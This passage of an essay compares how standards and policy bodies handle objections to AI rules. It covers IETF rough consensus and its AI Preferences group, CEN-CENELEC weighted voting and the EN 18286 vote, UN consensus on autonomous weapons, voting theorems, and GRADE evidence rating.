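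Two kinds of agreement don't count as consensus. One is capitulation, where people still see a serious flaw but are too tired to keep arguing. The group has to deal with the flaw even if the person who raised it has left. The other is horse-trading, where two people who object to each other's proposals both drop their objections, and both proposals go into the text. Resnick considers this worse than capitulation because it leaves two unsolved problems instead of one.

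This gives the chair a lot of power. The chair decides whether the group has considered an objection or just repeated that it's wrong, and has to know the subject well enough to recognise a good answer. An objector can appeal the chair's finding to the area director who supervises the group, then to the IETF's steering group, and finally to the Internet Architecture Board. Resnick admits that the case of five against a hundred would be extremely difficult for anyone hearing an appeal.

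### Two objectors and a possible thief

Suppose an IETF-style working group is drafting the invented clause, with the senders of the 100 submissions as its participants. When the chair asks who can't live with the clause, some of the sixty who complain about delay may decide they can put up with a month's wait. The two who fear theft can't accept the clause. They explain that an evaluator who receives a copy of the weights has to store it somewhere, and the clause doesn't require secure storage.

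The group can now work on whether an evaluator needs a copy of the weights. If not, the drafters can answer the objection by adding "without transferring the weights". If some tests do require a copy, the group might keep the clause, demand a secure site, and explain why it thinks the remaining risk is worth taking. The chair could then declare rough consensus even if the two objectors still disagree, but not merely because 98 other people hadn't raised the problem.

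As in a US consultation, objectors don't need incident data if they have a good argument. But the group's answer may have just as little evidence behind it, and the chair then has to judge which of two plausible arguments is better. The chair could mistake a confident reply from an experienced engineer for a good one.

The small developers could easily arrange a trade by offering to stop complaining about delay if the other two stopped complaining about theft. Everyone would then agree, but the clause would still delay small developers and let evaluators copy the weights.

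The objection about delay fits rough consensus less well. The group can study the cost surveys and discuss whether a shorter period would do, but whether small firms should bear the cost of a safety measure isn't a technical question. A chair who ruled that the group had "answered" it would be presenting a political decision as a technical one. The sixty are in a much stronger position under the European definition, since small developers are plainly an important interest, while the two might not be. The same 100 submissions could therefore hold up the draft over theft in a body that uses rough consensus and over delay in one that uses the European definition.

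### The AI Preferences group

Since January 2025, an IETF working group called AI Preferences has tried to reach rough consensus on how websites can state whether AI developers may use their content. The group's record is evidence of how rough consensus works in a divided industry, but not of how it would work for rare disasters, since this policy does not address catastrophic risks. Signatories of the EU code of practice promise to respect such machine-readable statements, and the drafting of the code was part of the reason for starting the group, as Cooper explains in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (2026).

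The group planned to finish its standards in August 2025. According to the minutes in the IETF's *AI Preferences*, in July it was looking for something "good enough to be shipped quickly". Open Future's *IETF AI Preferences vocabulary* (2025) explains that participants already disagreed about a broad category for AI use, and that the chairs narrowed the scope to get a first result out.

In September, the chairs of an IETF working group on AI preferences issued a last call, the final invitation to object before a draft leaves the group. Their slides for the next meeting, *AI Preferences Zürich* (2025), state that the last call "has failed". The group had seemed to be converging after an earlier meeting in Brussels. The chairs saw how strong the disagreements were only after many new participants had joined.

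The draft was stopped by an objection to its content, not by the number of newcomers. The IETF's *Enabling Publishers to Express Preferences for AI Crawlers* (2025) singles out the objection that AI is a technique and not a purpose. Search engines use AI throughout, so a publisher who refused "AI" might also be refusing to appear in search results. The update compares a preference about AI to one about whether anyone may process a web page with the programming language Python. Publishers care much less about the tools than about what happens to their work, such as whether it trains a model or appears in a summary.

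At the Zürich meeting in October 2025, the group therefore tried to define categories by a system's outputs instead of its inputs. The new proposal covered the production of large general-purpose models, AI output shown to users, and search results that link to the source and quote it word for word. The chairs thought consensus on training was possible but saw little agreement on other uses or on a category covering everything.

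By March 2026 the "AI output" category had drawn criticism too. Mark Nottingham, one of the chairs, reported that the group had removed many of the contentious terms from the draft, according to the minutes (IETF, 2026). The group made progress when it met but very little between meetings. The chairs were now aiming for a minimum viable product, the smallest standard that would be useful to anyone.

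In Toronto the next month, participants discussed the draft's wording. They agreed to delete "large" from the description of the models covered, because nobody could say how large a model had to be to count. They also dropped the definitions of "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning", which the draft did not need. In a poll of the room, 75% wanted to remove "verbatim" from the rule on search excerpts, so that a search engine could translate an excerpt or read it aloud. Another poll showed strong support for a broad definition of training that would cover AI models in general. The IETF's *AIPREF April 2026 Meeting Minutes* (2026) list these as preliminary decisions, subject to confirmation on the mailing list.

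The poll results didn't bind the group, although the percentages made them look like votes. The next drafts left out "verbatim", as the people in the room had wanted. On training, the draft of 19 August 2026, *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026), went against their preference and covered only models used to generate content. It kept just two categories, training and search, and carried a warning in capital letters that its contents "DO NOT REFLECT CONSENSUS", in whole or in part.

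In September, Keller and Thomson added a category for AI use, which covers material that a system fetches itself to answer a question, but they kept the warning. The participants still disagree about much more than wording. In Toronto, publishers' advocates argued that chatbots were replacing the search traffic that small sites depend on, and sometimes garbled the material they took, producing "Frankenstein recipes". Another participant replied that controlling what people do with published information goes against the basic bargain of the open web. In *The Free and Open Web Is Under Attack at the IETF* (2026), Tori Noble of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, likewise defends automated access because journalists and researchers depend on it.

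On 30 October 2026 Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they would support a signal that the group hadn't reviewed. Kevin Kelley of Anthropic had submitted it the same day in a draft titled *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*. A website would add a few lines to robots.txt, the file that holds its instructions for crawlers, to ask all participating companies at once not to train on its content. The IETF's page for the draft marks it as having no formal standing. Anyone can submit such a draft, and people submit more than 1,000 a year.

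In Digiday's *WTF is the AI training opt-out policy token?*, Alex Springer of SPUR, a coalition of publishers that includes the BBC and the Guardian's owner, called the announcement "the antithesis" of the IETF's way of working. Springer also objected that the signal treats silence as permission to train. The companies did borrow the working group's definition of training, the part it was closest to agreeing on, but they left out search and other AI uses.

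Cooper thinks the signal may become the de facto standard whatever the IETF decides. In early November the group had nearly settled its definition of training and had provisionally agreed on most of its definition for search, but it was still arguing about AI use. It had also missed its second deadline, August 2026, which, according to the IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)*, it had set in the month of the failed last call.

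### When any one party can say no

Diplomats often use "consensus" in a stricter sense, to mean that no state formally objects, so a state that stays silent counts as consenting. The UN talks on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human intervention, take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose conferences decide this way. The convention has more than 120 member states, and any of them can block a decision by objecting, even if no other state finds its reason convincing. The chair can't dismiss the objection on the grounds that other states have answered it.

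In 2021 many states wanted to start negotiating a treaty on these weapons. The United States and Russia were among those opposed, and the conference agreed only to more discussion. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly, which does not require consensus, voted 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, for a resolution calling for further talks. The resolution showed where most governments stood but could not bind the states that disagreed.

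The Geneva talks began in 2014 and continued under a 2023 mandate, which required a group of experts to work out, by consensus, the elements of a possible agreement and report to the convention's review conference in 2026. The mandate left open whether the agreement would be legally binding. The United States has long preferred nonbinding measures, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. In November 2026 governments agreed to start developing international rules.

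The case for such a veto is that a treaty on autonomous weapons does little if the countries building them stay out. The history of efforts to ban landmines supports both sides. When talks under the same convention failed to produce a ban, a group of states negotiated one elsewhere and opened it for signature in 1997. The resulting treaty was much stricter than anything agreed under the convention, but the United States, Russia and China never joined.

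If the invented clause needed consensus in this sense, either of the people worried about theft could block it, and so could any of the sixty who dislike the delay, however strong or weak their arguments were. The supporters would probably have to accept "should consider giving access" or go without a clause.

### Delay, exhaustion and the chair's power

Critics complain that consensus is slow. The AI Preferences group gave itself about seven months to write a standard and had not finished after 22. Some of that time was useful, because a standard published in September 2025 might have led publishers to opt out of search by mistake. Resnick argues that forcing a decision by majority makes later disputes worse, because people learn to pick a side instead of looking for a solution.

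But while a group argues, the existing situation continues, so anyone who likes it has no reason to hurry. In the case of the invented clause, developers who oppose outside evaluation get their way for as long as there is no text. A deadline with a default can change that. The AI Act, for instance, allowed the European Commission to impose common rules if the code of practice wasn't ready by August 2025, so developers couldn't count on escaping rules by dragging out the drafting.

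Long procedures also wear down people with little money. The AI Preferences group or its members have met in Bangkok, Brussels, London, Madrid, Zürich and Toronto. People can join many of the meetings remotely, and the mailing list is open to everyone, but a company can pay someone to follow every thread and a small publisher usually can't. Resnick's rule against capitulation protects objections that somebody has already raised, because the group must answer them even after the objector gives up, but it doesn't help with objections that nobody had time to write down. The European definition offers less protection, because opposition is no longer "sustained" once the objector stops turning up.

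Another complaint is that consensus removes everything controversial from a text. The August 2026 draft seems to be an example, since it had only two categories left and required no one to respect a publisher's wishes. The chairs argued that websites had no standard way to express any preference about AI, so even a small standard would be an improvement. That is fair if the group returns to the harder questions, as it did in September when it restored AI use. In a safety text, the part removed may be the part that would make it effective. A clause requiring "access", without specifying how many days or what the evaluator can see, would be easy to agree on but could be satisfied without allowing much testing.

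When a group decides without counting votes, its chair has to judge whether an objection has been answered or an interest is too small to matter, and the chair can be wrong or partial. The IETF limits this danger by requiring reasons, making final decisions on a public mailing list, and allowing appeals. The chairs of the EU code had similar power over the text, but participants had no comparable right of appeal. The people who hear IETF appeals, however, come from the same community as the chairs and have no power over a company that ignores the group. When the four companies announced their own signal, the publishers had no chair's decision to appeal.

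## Deciding by vote

When a proposal goes to a vote, the chair no longer makes the final judgement. In CEN and CENELEC, the chair of a technical committee still decides whether a draft has enough consensus to be sent to the countries. If that remains in doubt, the committee's members can settle it by majority, but they have to record any sustained opposition. The national standards organisations then vote on the draft, and the outcome depends mostly on the count.

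Under CEN-CENELEC's *Internal Regulations Part 2* (2026), countries normally vote on a draft twice. The first vote is part of the Enquiry, when the public can also comment. The second, the Formal Vote, is on the final text. After it, the committee can make technical changes only in exceptional cases, to prevent a deficient standard. Formal Votes must be unconditional, so a country can't approve the text while excluding a clause it dislikes. A country that votes no has to give its reasons.

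### How CEN and CENELEC count

Each of the 34 member countries has one vote in each organisation, and abstentions don't count. CEN adopts a standard if it passes two tests:

- at least 55% of the votes cast are in favour, and
- the countries in favour have at least 65% of the population of all the countries that voted.

CENELEC requires a simple majority of the votes cast and at least 71% of the weighted votes. The weights range from 3 for Malta and Iceland to 29 for the largest countries. Germany has about 200 times as many people as Iceland but only about ten times the weight, so small countries have more influence on CENELEC's second requirement than on CEN's.

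Take five invented countries with 80, 65, 40, 10 and 5 million people, 200 million in all. Under CEN's rule, three possible alliances would do as follows if every country voted:

| Countries in favour (millions) | Share of votes | Share of population | Result |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| 40, 10 and 5 | 60% | 27.5% | Fails |
| 80 and 65 | 40% | 72.5% | Fails |
| 80, 40 and 10 | 60% | 65% | Passes |

The three smallest countries fail because they have too few people, even though they are a majority. The two largest have enough people but fail because they have too few votes. The third alliance only just passes. It would fail in CENELEC, where real countries of about these sizes have weights of 29, 29, 27, 10 and 7. Its three members would have 66 of the 102 weighted votes, or 65%, and a proposal needs 71% to pass.

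Abstentions can change the result too. Suppose the countries with 80, 10 and 5 million people vote yes and the other two vote no. The yes side has 47.5% of the population and loses. If the country of 65 million abstains instead, its population drops out of the total, the yes side's share rises to 70%, and the draft passes. A country should abstain if its interested parties can't agree, so a draft may pass because objectors in one large country could prevent a yes vote but couldn't secure a no vote.

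Suppose the draft contains the invented clause about 30 days' access. The people who sent the 100 submissions have no vote and can only try to persuade their national organisations. If the sixty who complain about delay all live in the two smallest countries and persuade both to vote no, the draft still passes, with 60% of the votes and 92.5% of the population. If the two who fear theft live in the largest country and persuade it alone to vote no, the draft gets 80% of the votes but only 60% of the population, and fails. The strength of the arguments is the same in both cases, and the results differ only because of where the objectors live.

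### Two counts for standards the Commission requests

When the European Commission has requested a standard, as it did for the AI Act, clause 6.4 of the regulations requires votes to be counted twice, once for all 34 members and once for only the 29 from the European Economic Area (here the EU countries, Norway and Iceland). The other five members, the United Kingdom, Türkiye, Switzerland, Serbia and North Macedonia, have 27% of the 34 members' combined population. Clause 6.5 applies the usual thresholds to both counts.

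A draft becomes a standard if it passes both counts and is rejected if it fails both. If it passes only among the EEA members, it still becomes a standard, but the five members outside the EEA don't have to implement it unless they voted for it. If it passes only among all 34, the result is "pending". CEN's *Voting policy* gives the technical committee two weeks to discuss the matter before it goes to the Technical Board, which oversees the standards programme. If the board can't agree either, its EEA members decide by weighted vote.

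Members outside the EEA therefore can't block a requested standard that the EEA members support, or pass one that they oppose. CEN changed its rules this way to comply with a 2022 EU regulation. For other standards, the second count can only overturn a rejection in the first.

If all 29 EEA members vote, any 14 of them can block a draft, whatever their populations. Germany and France together have exactly a third of the EEA members' population, which is slightly too little to block a draft, but they could block one with the Netherlands.

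JTC 21, the AI committee, belongs to both organisations, so either rule could apply. The regulations assign each of a joint committee's projects to CEN or CENELEC, depending on who runs the committee's secretariat (Danish Standards, for JTC 21), and the project follows that organisation's voting rules. The draft of EN 18286, the quality management standard, went to "the CEN Enquiry", according to the foreword of CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), so it had to meet CEN's 55% and 65% thresholds. A joint committee can move a project to the other organisation by simple majority if the content fits better there, which would change the thresholds.

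### More than 400 requests to reconsider

Most of the arguing happens before any country votes. In JTC 21's working groups, an editor proposes an answer to each comment on a draft. A participant who disagrees with the answer can file a "reconsideration request", which the group discusses at a meeting.

In December 2025, one working group was finishing its review of more than 400 such requests on the draft standard for risk management, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). The draft covers how a company finds and reduces risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and how it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. People would disagree about that last step even if they agreed on the facts. To save time, the group had already set aside contributions for a catalogue of risks. Portail Qualité,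 a Luxembourg government website, still lists the risk management standard as under development, alongside the published EN 18286.

The committee was late. The Commission had made its request in May 2023, and the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems were then due to apply in August 2026. Commission officials blamed the delays largely on a shortage of technical expertise. In October 2025 the Technical Boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted the exceptional measures that allowed a draft to go straight to publication after a positive Enquiry. CEN-CENELEC announced that the boards had also asked JTC 21 to form a small group of experts already active in the committee, who would finish six of the most delayed drafts and then send them to the working groups "for information and final comments".

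CMS's *Speed vs Safety* (2025) reports that several committee members objected and expected the measures to undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences. The fast-tracked drafts dealt with trustworthiness, datasets and bias, where agreement was already proving difficult. Supporters replied that the Enquiry would remain open to everyone. The committee's chair then drew up an implementation plan that took the experts' concerns into account, according to the November 2025 issue of ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter*.

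The critics' concern about the working groups was reasonable, since experts have less influence when they comment on a nearly finished text than when they help write it. With less negotiation beforehand, voters have to catch more of the problems at the Enquiry stage. The vote on the first AI Act standard to reach that stage showed that it could stop a draft.

### How EN 18286 failed and then passed

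The working group agreed unanimously on the draft of EN 18286 on 14 October 2025, the first day of the meeting at which the boards adopted the fast track. The Enquiry opened two weeks later and closed in January 2026. The draft failed both of CEN's tests because too few countries voted for it and those countries had too few people. The Enquiry also produced 1,288 comments. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports these results but not how many countries voted each way.

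A working group can agree unanimously and still lose the vote, because its members don't cast the votes. National organisations appoint these experts, who serve in a personal capacity. The regulations advise the experts to keep national positions in mind to reduce the risk of rejection later. Many of the voting countries may also have followed the work from a distance. JTC 21's plenary meeting in November 2025 drew about 200 participants from 22 European countries, so at least 12 of the 34 member countries had no one there.

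The fast track may have lost the draft some votes. CEN advises countries with technical comments to vote yes at the Enquiry only if they could accept the draft without the changes they asked for, because the Formal Vote might not take place. After October 2025 this was a real possibility, so a country that wanted a change in the first edition had a good reason to vote no, even if it liked most of the text. It is not known how many countries reasoned this way.

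Because the draft had failed, the committee couldn't skip the Formal Vote. The editor proposed an answer to each comment, and the committee scheduled a five-day meeting in London in early March for the reconsideration requests. The Formal Vote closed on 11 June 2026, according to iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026). The standard passed this time, and CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* dates the approval to June. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act* (2026) dates the adoption to 12 July, and CEN-CENELEC announced the publication at the end of July.

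At least one passage, the description of the standard's scope, changed after the Enquiry draft. The draft described the scope as requirements for organisations that provide AI systems. The later description adds that the standard is primarily for organisations that put high-risk systems on the market or into service, and it drops the word "improvement" from the list of things the requirements cover. Both edits are small, but the first would matter to a company that sells only low-risk systems.

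CEN's guidance also limits how countries should vote in the second round, the Formal Vote. A country that voted no at the Enquiry should vote yes unless the committee rejected its technical comments or changed the text so much that the country can't accept it. A country that voted yes should switch only if the draft has changed substantially or the review for the Commission was negative. If a country breaks these rules and its vote causes the standard to fail, the committee's secretary contacts it to discuss changing its position.

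The Commission has no vote, but it can influence the result through that review. A standard has its special legal effect only if the Commission cites it, so countries have little reason to approve one it will reject. When Commission officials found a cybersecurity draft inadequate in late 2025, the drafting team began a comprehensive rewrite before the draft had reached the Enquiry.

### What skipping the Formal Vote does to an objection

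Under the ordinary rules, a committee must decide what to do about every comment from the Enquiry. It can skip the Formal Vote only if the Enquiry vote was positive and the committee accepted no technical changes. If it accepted even one, the countries have to vote on the new text.

The October 2025 measure postponed this work to the next version of the standard. Suppose the invented clause had passed the Enquiry and gone straight to publication, and the committee agreed with the two people worried about theft that it should say "without transferring the weights". The first edition would still appear without those words. Until the second edition came out, companies could follow the first and evaluators could still receive copies of the weights. CEN and CENELEC said JTC 21 would start preparing the next version immediately after publication. The regulations require only a review within five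 years.

EN 18286 failed its vote in January, so the committee had to deal with the 1,288 comments before the draft could go forward. If it had passed, the comments could have waited for the next edition. Under the fast track, the worst result for an objector was therefore a draft that passed with the flaw still in it.

CEN and CENELEC plan to make direct publication the default for all their standards from the first quarter of 2027. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Improving the EN Development Process*, the committee will have six weeks after a positive Enquiry to choose the next step. If it does not answer in that time, the central office will publish the draft. Drafts in which the committee makes technical changes will still go to a Formal Vote, which will take four weeks instead of eight.

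This plan protects objectors better than the 2025 measure, since the committee must consider all the comments before direct publication. It also makes objections harder to accept. A committee that agrees with an objection can change the text and go through another vote, or it can publish at once and leave the change for a future revision. When a deadline is near, the committee will be tempted to postpone the change, especially if the objection, like the one about theft, concerns something that hasn't happened yet.

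### Votes without a public record

Outsiders can't easily find out who argued for what in JTC 21. Corporate Europe Observatory, the campaign group that criticised the drafting of the EU code, complained that the committee's members, the interests they represent and the minutes of its meetings are not public, and argued that large technology companies dominate the work. The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry into the complaint with a letter of 26 September 2025, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. She pointed out that the committee's standards involve broad choices about safety and fundamental rights, and that the EU's Court of Justice treats harmonised standards as part of EU law even though private organisations write them.

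The European Commission replied that it monitors the work closely but may not interfere in the technical content. Seven of its officials were registered with JTC 21 as observers. The Commission had earlier told the campaigners that it didn't receive the minutes directly and held no documents showing the experts' affiliations. In April 2026, Anjinho wrote in the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* that the reply had clarified how the Commission monitors the committee, but she still wanted to know whether it could legally demand more openness.

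Votes are harder to interpret when outsiders cannot see which parties each national organisation listened to at home. A vote of 20 countries could reflect 20 separate debates or the same few companies taking part in all of them. The count would be the same either way, but 20 separate debates would be much better evidence that the text is sound.

### When a majority is likely to be right

In 1785 the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet worked out the conditions under which a majority is a good guide to the truth. His jury theorem assumes that a question has two possible answers, one of them correct, that each voter has the same chance p of choosing correctly, and that the voters' errors are independent. If p is above one half, a majority is more likely to be right than a single voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. The majority does worse than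 a single voter if p is below one half, and its chance of being right then approaches zero.

For nine voters who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right if at least five of them are:

P = sum for k = 5 to 9 of C(9, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(9 − k) ≈ 0.73

Here C(9, k) is the number of ways to pick k voters out of nine. The group is right 73% of the time, although no member is right more than 60% of the time. With 101 such voters, the figure is about 98%. If each of the nine is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 27% of the time, and adding voters lowers that figure further.

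The assumption that voters judge independently is the one most likely to fail in AI safety. If all nine voters rely on the same study, they are right or wrong together, and the majority is right 60% of the time, the same as one voter. If they form three groups of three, each following its own source, they count as three independent voters, and the majority is right 65% of the time. Voters on AI standards have few sources to choose from because developers hold much of the evidence, and many will have read the same reports.

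A committee also can't use the theorem to find out whether its members' chance of being right is above or below one half. It is probably above one half on everyday questions, but it may not be on a rare danger, because a long run without accidents can mislead a whole profession in the same direction. Taking a vote doesn't settle the matter, since a group that is usually wrong can be just as unanimous as one that is usually right.

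Condorcet's result is about simple majorities, but the European rules require larger ones. If the nine voters are each right 60% of the time, requiring six votes instead of a simple majority of five reduces the chance of adopting a bad clause from 27% to 10%. It also reduces the chance of adopting a good one from 73% to 48%. A high threshold makes sense if a bad rule does more damage than no rule. If the clause would prevent a catastrophe, failing to adopt it is the worse mistake, and a high threshold makes that mistake more common.

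Equal votes are also not the best way to find the truth if some voters know more than others. For independent voters, the most accurate weights are proportional to the logarithm of p / (1 − p), where p is a voter's probability of being right. A voter who is right 90% of the time should then outweigh five who are each right 60% of the time. A committee would need to know everyone's record to use this formula, and hardly anyone has a record on questions like whether evaluators will leak a model. CEN's population weights serve a different purpose, since a country's size doesn't make its people better judges of AI risks.

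The theorem therefore gives some support to voting on factual objections when the voters have investigated them separately and have reason to trust their judgement. It gives little support to the European votes, because a country balancing its domestic interests isn't trying to estimate the truth.

### When the reasons and the decision don't match

A group can also contradict itself even when each member is consistent. Suppose a committee of three must decide whether to require safety tests. All three agree that it should do so only if the tests work and the danger is serious.

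| | Do the tests work? | Is the danger serious? | Require tests? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Member B | Yes | No | No |
| Member C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Two of the three members think the tests work, and two think the danger is serious. Under its own standard, the committee should require tests, but two members vote against them. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager studied this problem in courts with several judges. The philosopher Philip Pettit called the general version the discursive dilemma.

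The committee can avoid the contradiction by voting only on the two premises and accepting the conclusion they imply, in which case it requires tests. It can also vote only on the conclusion, in which case it rejects the tests. Because the choice of method determines the result, a committee should choose the method before anyone knows how the members will vote.

Neither method is always more accurate. Suppose each member has a 60% chance of being right about each premise, and errors are independent. If both premises are true, voting on the premises leads to tests, the correct result, 42% of the time, while voting on the conclusion does so only 30% of the time. But if the danger is serious and the tests don't work, voting on the premises leads to useless tests 23% of the time, compared with 15% for voting on the conclusion. The choice again depends on whether a missing safeguard or a pointless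 one would be worse.

Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that any voting method will sometimes give incomplete or inconsistent answers if it accepts every consistent combination of views, treats all members alike and handles every question in the same way. Voting on premises avoids this by treating some questions as more basic than others. A committee can also avoid inconsistency by letting one member decide or by leaving some questions open.

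A committee therefore can't always explain its decision by adding up its members' opinions, though this doesn't make voting irrational and the three members may never split in this way. A US agency that rejected the tests while stating that they worked and that the danger was serious would have trouble defending its reasoning in court. A standards body that votes only yes or no on a whole text avoids this contradiction but learns less from the result. Two countries may reject the same draft because one finds it too strict and the other too weak. The committee has to read their justifications to find this out, and a change that persuades one country may end any chance of persuading the other.

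### Voting on who should bear the cost

When an objection is about values, there may be no correct answer for a majority to find. Voting can still be justified as fair, because people who disagree need a common rule and none of them has a better claim than the others to decide. In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May formalized this idea by proving that, for a choice between two options, simple majority is the only rule that always gives a result (possibly a tie), treats all voters equally, treats both options equally, and lets a single change of mind break a tie.

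This argument applies to the question of whether small developers should bear the cost of a month's wait. Even if a committee first agreed on how much the wait would cost, some members would think it justified and others would not, and nobody could show that either side was wrong. If a chair decided, the chair's values would replace everyone else's. Some panels that grade evidence also end with a vote, for much the same reason.

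But May's theorem assumes the list of voters is settled, and in AI policy people often disagree about who should be on it. Counted as votes, the 100 submissions on the invented clause would defeat it by 70 to 30, but they came only from people who chose to write in. Small developers had a direct financial reason to do so. The people a dangerous model might harm are far more numerous, and most have never heard of the clause.

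European voting deals with part of this problem. The electorate is fixed in advance, so an organised campaign can't add voters, and CEN's population test prevents a group of small countries from outvoting countries with most of the population. But the thresholds favour the status quo, which departs from May's conditions. The voters are also unelected standards organisations, so when they vote on how much risk to fundamental rights is acceptable, the argument from fairness depends on how well each of them consulted in its own country.

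A majority vote also gives the same weight to someone a clause would mildly inconvenience as to someone it would put out of business. The sixty could lose to a large majority that would hardly notice the benefit, and the two who fear theft could lose even if they were right about a disaster. Consensus protects such people better because the others have to negotiate with them before going ahead. A committee that prefers to vote can still offer them a concession, such as a shorter period of access for small developers, then vote on the amended clause.

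## Scoring objections by the strength of their evidence

A vote gives equal weight to delegates who have read every study and those who have read none. Many panels that write medical guidelines rate how far they can trust the evidence before they debate what to recommend. They use GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), a system that a working group of researchers and clinicians has been developing since 2000. *The GRADE evidence-to-decision framework* (Neumann, Brignardello-Petersen and colleagues, 2016) reports that more than 90 organisations were using it by 2016, including the World Health Organization (WHO).

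### How GRADE rates evidence

A panel first specifies which patients and which treatment it is asking about, what the treatment is being compared with, and which outcomes matter to the patients. It marks each outcome as critical to the decision or as important but not critical. Researchers then look for all the relevant studies and estimate the treatment's effect on each outcome.

They rate the evidence separately for each outcome, because the same trials can be reliable about deaths and unreliable about quality of life if many patients stopped answering the questionnaires. Schünemann, Brożek and colleagues (2013), in *GRADE Handbook*, define four levels of certainty:

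| Certainty | The true effect |
|---|---|
| High | lies close to the estimate, and the raters are very confident of this |
| Moderate | is likely to be close, but could be substantially different |
| Low | may be substantially different |
| Very low | is likely to be substantially different |

All four levels describe how close an estimate probably is to the truth, not how likely a good or bad outcome is.

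The starting level depends on the type of study. Randomised trials, in which researchers assign treatment at random, start at high. Observational studies, in which researchers only record what happens, start at low because the treated and untreated patients may differ in ways nobody measured. *Core GRADE 4* (2025), part of a seven-part restatement of the system, keeps these starting levels.

Raters can then lower the level for any of five reasons: flawed methods, unexplained conflicts between results, indirect evidence, imprecise estimates, or signs that unfavourable studies were never published. They usually take off one level for a serious problem and two for a very serious one.

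Graders can also raise a rating, mostly for observational studies. The evidence may gain a level if an effect more than doubles or halves a risk, since bias is unlikely to explain all of it. It may also gain a level if the effect grows with the dose, or shows up even though the likely biases should have hidden it. For example, a review covering 38 million patients found higher death rates in for-profit hospitals, although the non-profit hospitals probably treated sicker people. That bias should have made the for-profit hospitals look better, so the evidence that they did worse could rise from low to moderate.

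Indirectness matters most for AI. A panel on avian flu had good trials of antiviral drugs, but only against seasonal flu. The panel lowered its rating of the evidence from high to low because the avian virus might respond much less to the drugs. Panels also lower the rating when a study measures a stand-in for the real outcome, such as bone density instead of fractures. A model's score on a safety test is a stand-in for harm in the world, and the researchers may have tested an older model than the one a rule will cover.

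A panel's overall rating of the evidence is normally the lowest rating given to the evidence for any outcome it considers critical. For example, there is good evidence that giving preventive antibiotics to patients on ventilators reduces infections, but much weaker evidence on whether it breeds resistant bacteria. The overall rating is low if the panel considers resistance critical, and high if it considers resistance merely important. The panel's values can therefore change the rating before anyone has discussed a recommendation.

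NHMRC's *Assessing certainty of evidence*, a guide from Australia's medical research council, points out that certainty on this scale can't fall below "very low", however many faults the evidence has. A few reported cases can therefore get the same label as evidence with far worse problems. Expert opinion has no level of its own. Schünemann and colleagues treat it as an interpretation of evidence, and want the panel to describe the evidence the experts are interpreting.

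Reviewers add and subtract levels, but the handbook describes GRADE as "not a quantitative system". If a set of trials has three small weaknesses, one reviewer may leave its rating at high and another may lower it to moderate. Both are following the rules as long as they explain why.

### From evidence to a decision

A panel can be certain of an effect and still unsure what to recommend. For one kind of lung cancer, good trials show that adding chemotherapy to radiotherapy lengthens life by a few months but makes the treatment harder to bear. Patients will disagree about whether that is worth it, so a panel may recommend the combination only weakly. (Panels sometimes do the reverse and make strong recommendations on weak evidence.)

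GRADE's Evidence to Decision framework is a form that a panel fills in to answer the remaining questions. *The GRADE Evidence to Decision (EtD) framework* (Moberg, Oxman and colleagues, 2018) describes the version for health policy. The panel first asks whether the problem is a priority, how large the benefits and harms are, and how certain the evidence is. It then considers how much the people affected value each outcome, whether the benefits outweigh the harms, and what the policy costs. Finally, it asks whether the policy is fair to disadvantaged groups, acceptable to the people involved, and feasible. For each question, the panel records its judgement, the research behind it, and any other considerations, such as local data or assumptions.

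Because values have their own row, two members can see whether they disagree about what a policy would do or about whether the result is worth having.

Moberg and colleagues use an example based on WHO guidelines. In some poor areas, trained facilitators hold monthly meetings where women discuss problems around pregnancy and birth and plan what to do about them. The panel thought the benefits were moderate, the harms trivial and the certainty of the evidence low. The costs were moderate, though uncertain, but the meetings were probably good value for money, and they had helped the poorest women most. The panel recommended the meetings for rural areas with little access to health services and asked for continued monitoring.

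Evidence about policies is often of low or very low certainty, but officials still have to decide. They can adopt a policy in full, adopt it and study its effects, run a pilot, adopt it only in some places, postpone the decision, or reject it. A pilot of the invented clause might give evaluators 30 days with the models of three volunteer developers. The drafters would then have direct evidence on delay and test quality, but they would learn little about the risk of theft from three uneventful visits.

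Neumann and colleagues asked the ten methodologists who led 15 guideline panels between 2012 and 2014 how earlier versions of the form had worked. They liked it overall, but six panels had major difficulty weighing benefits against harms because members couldn't judge the size of an effect consistently. Three panels without health economists struggled to compare costs with benefits, and the only panel with economists found the questions on costs too superficial. The GRADE working group has since revised the form to address some of these complaints. All ten methodologists belonged to that group, which makes their praise less convincing and their complaints more credible.

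### When the panel still disagrees

The form doesn't combine the answers into a decision, so a divided panel may have to vote. Jaeschke, in *Use of GRADE grid to reach decisions on clinical practice guidelines*, describes how the Surviving Sepsis Campaign did this for its 2008 guidelines on sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. To recommend a disputed treatment, the panel needed at least 50% of the participants in favour and fewer than 20% preferring the alternative. It called a recommendation "strong" only if at least 70% wanted it to be strong. Three of the votes went like this:

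| Treatment | Strongly for | Weakly for | Neutral | Weakly against | Strongly against |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Steroids when blood pressure stays low despite treatment | 5 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Preventive antibiotics on a ventilator | 0 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 1 |
| Activated protein C for patients at high risk of death | 6 | 15 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

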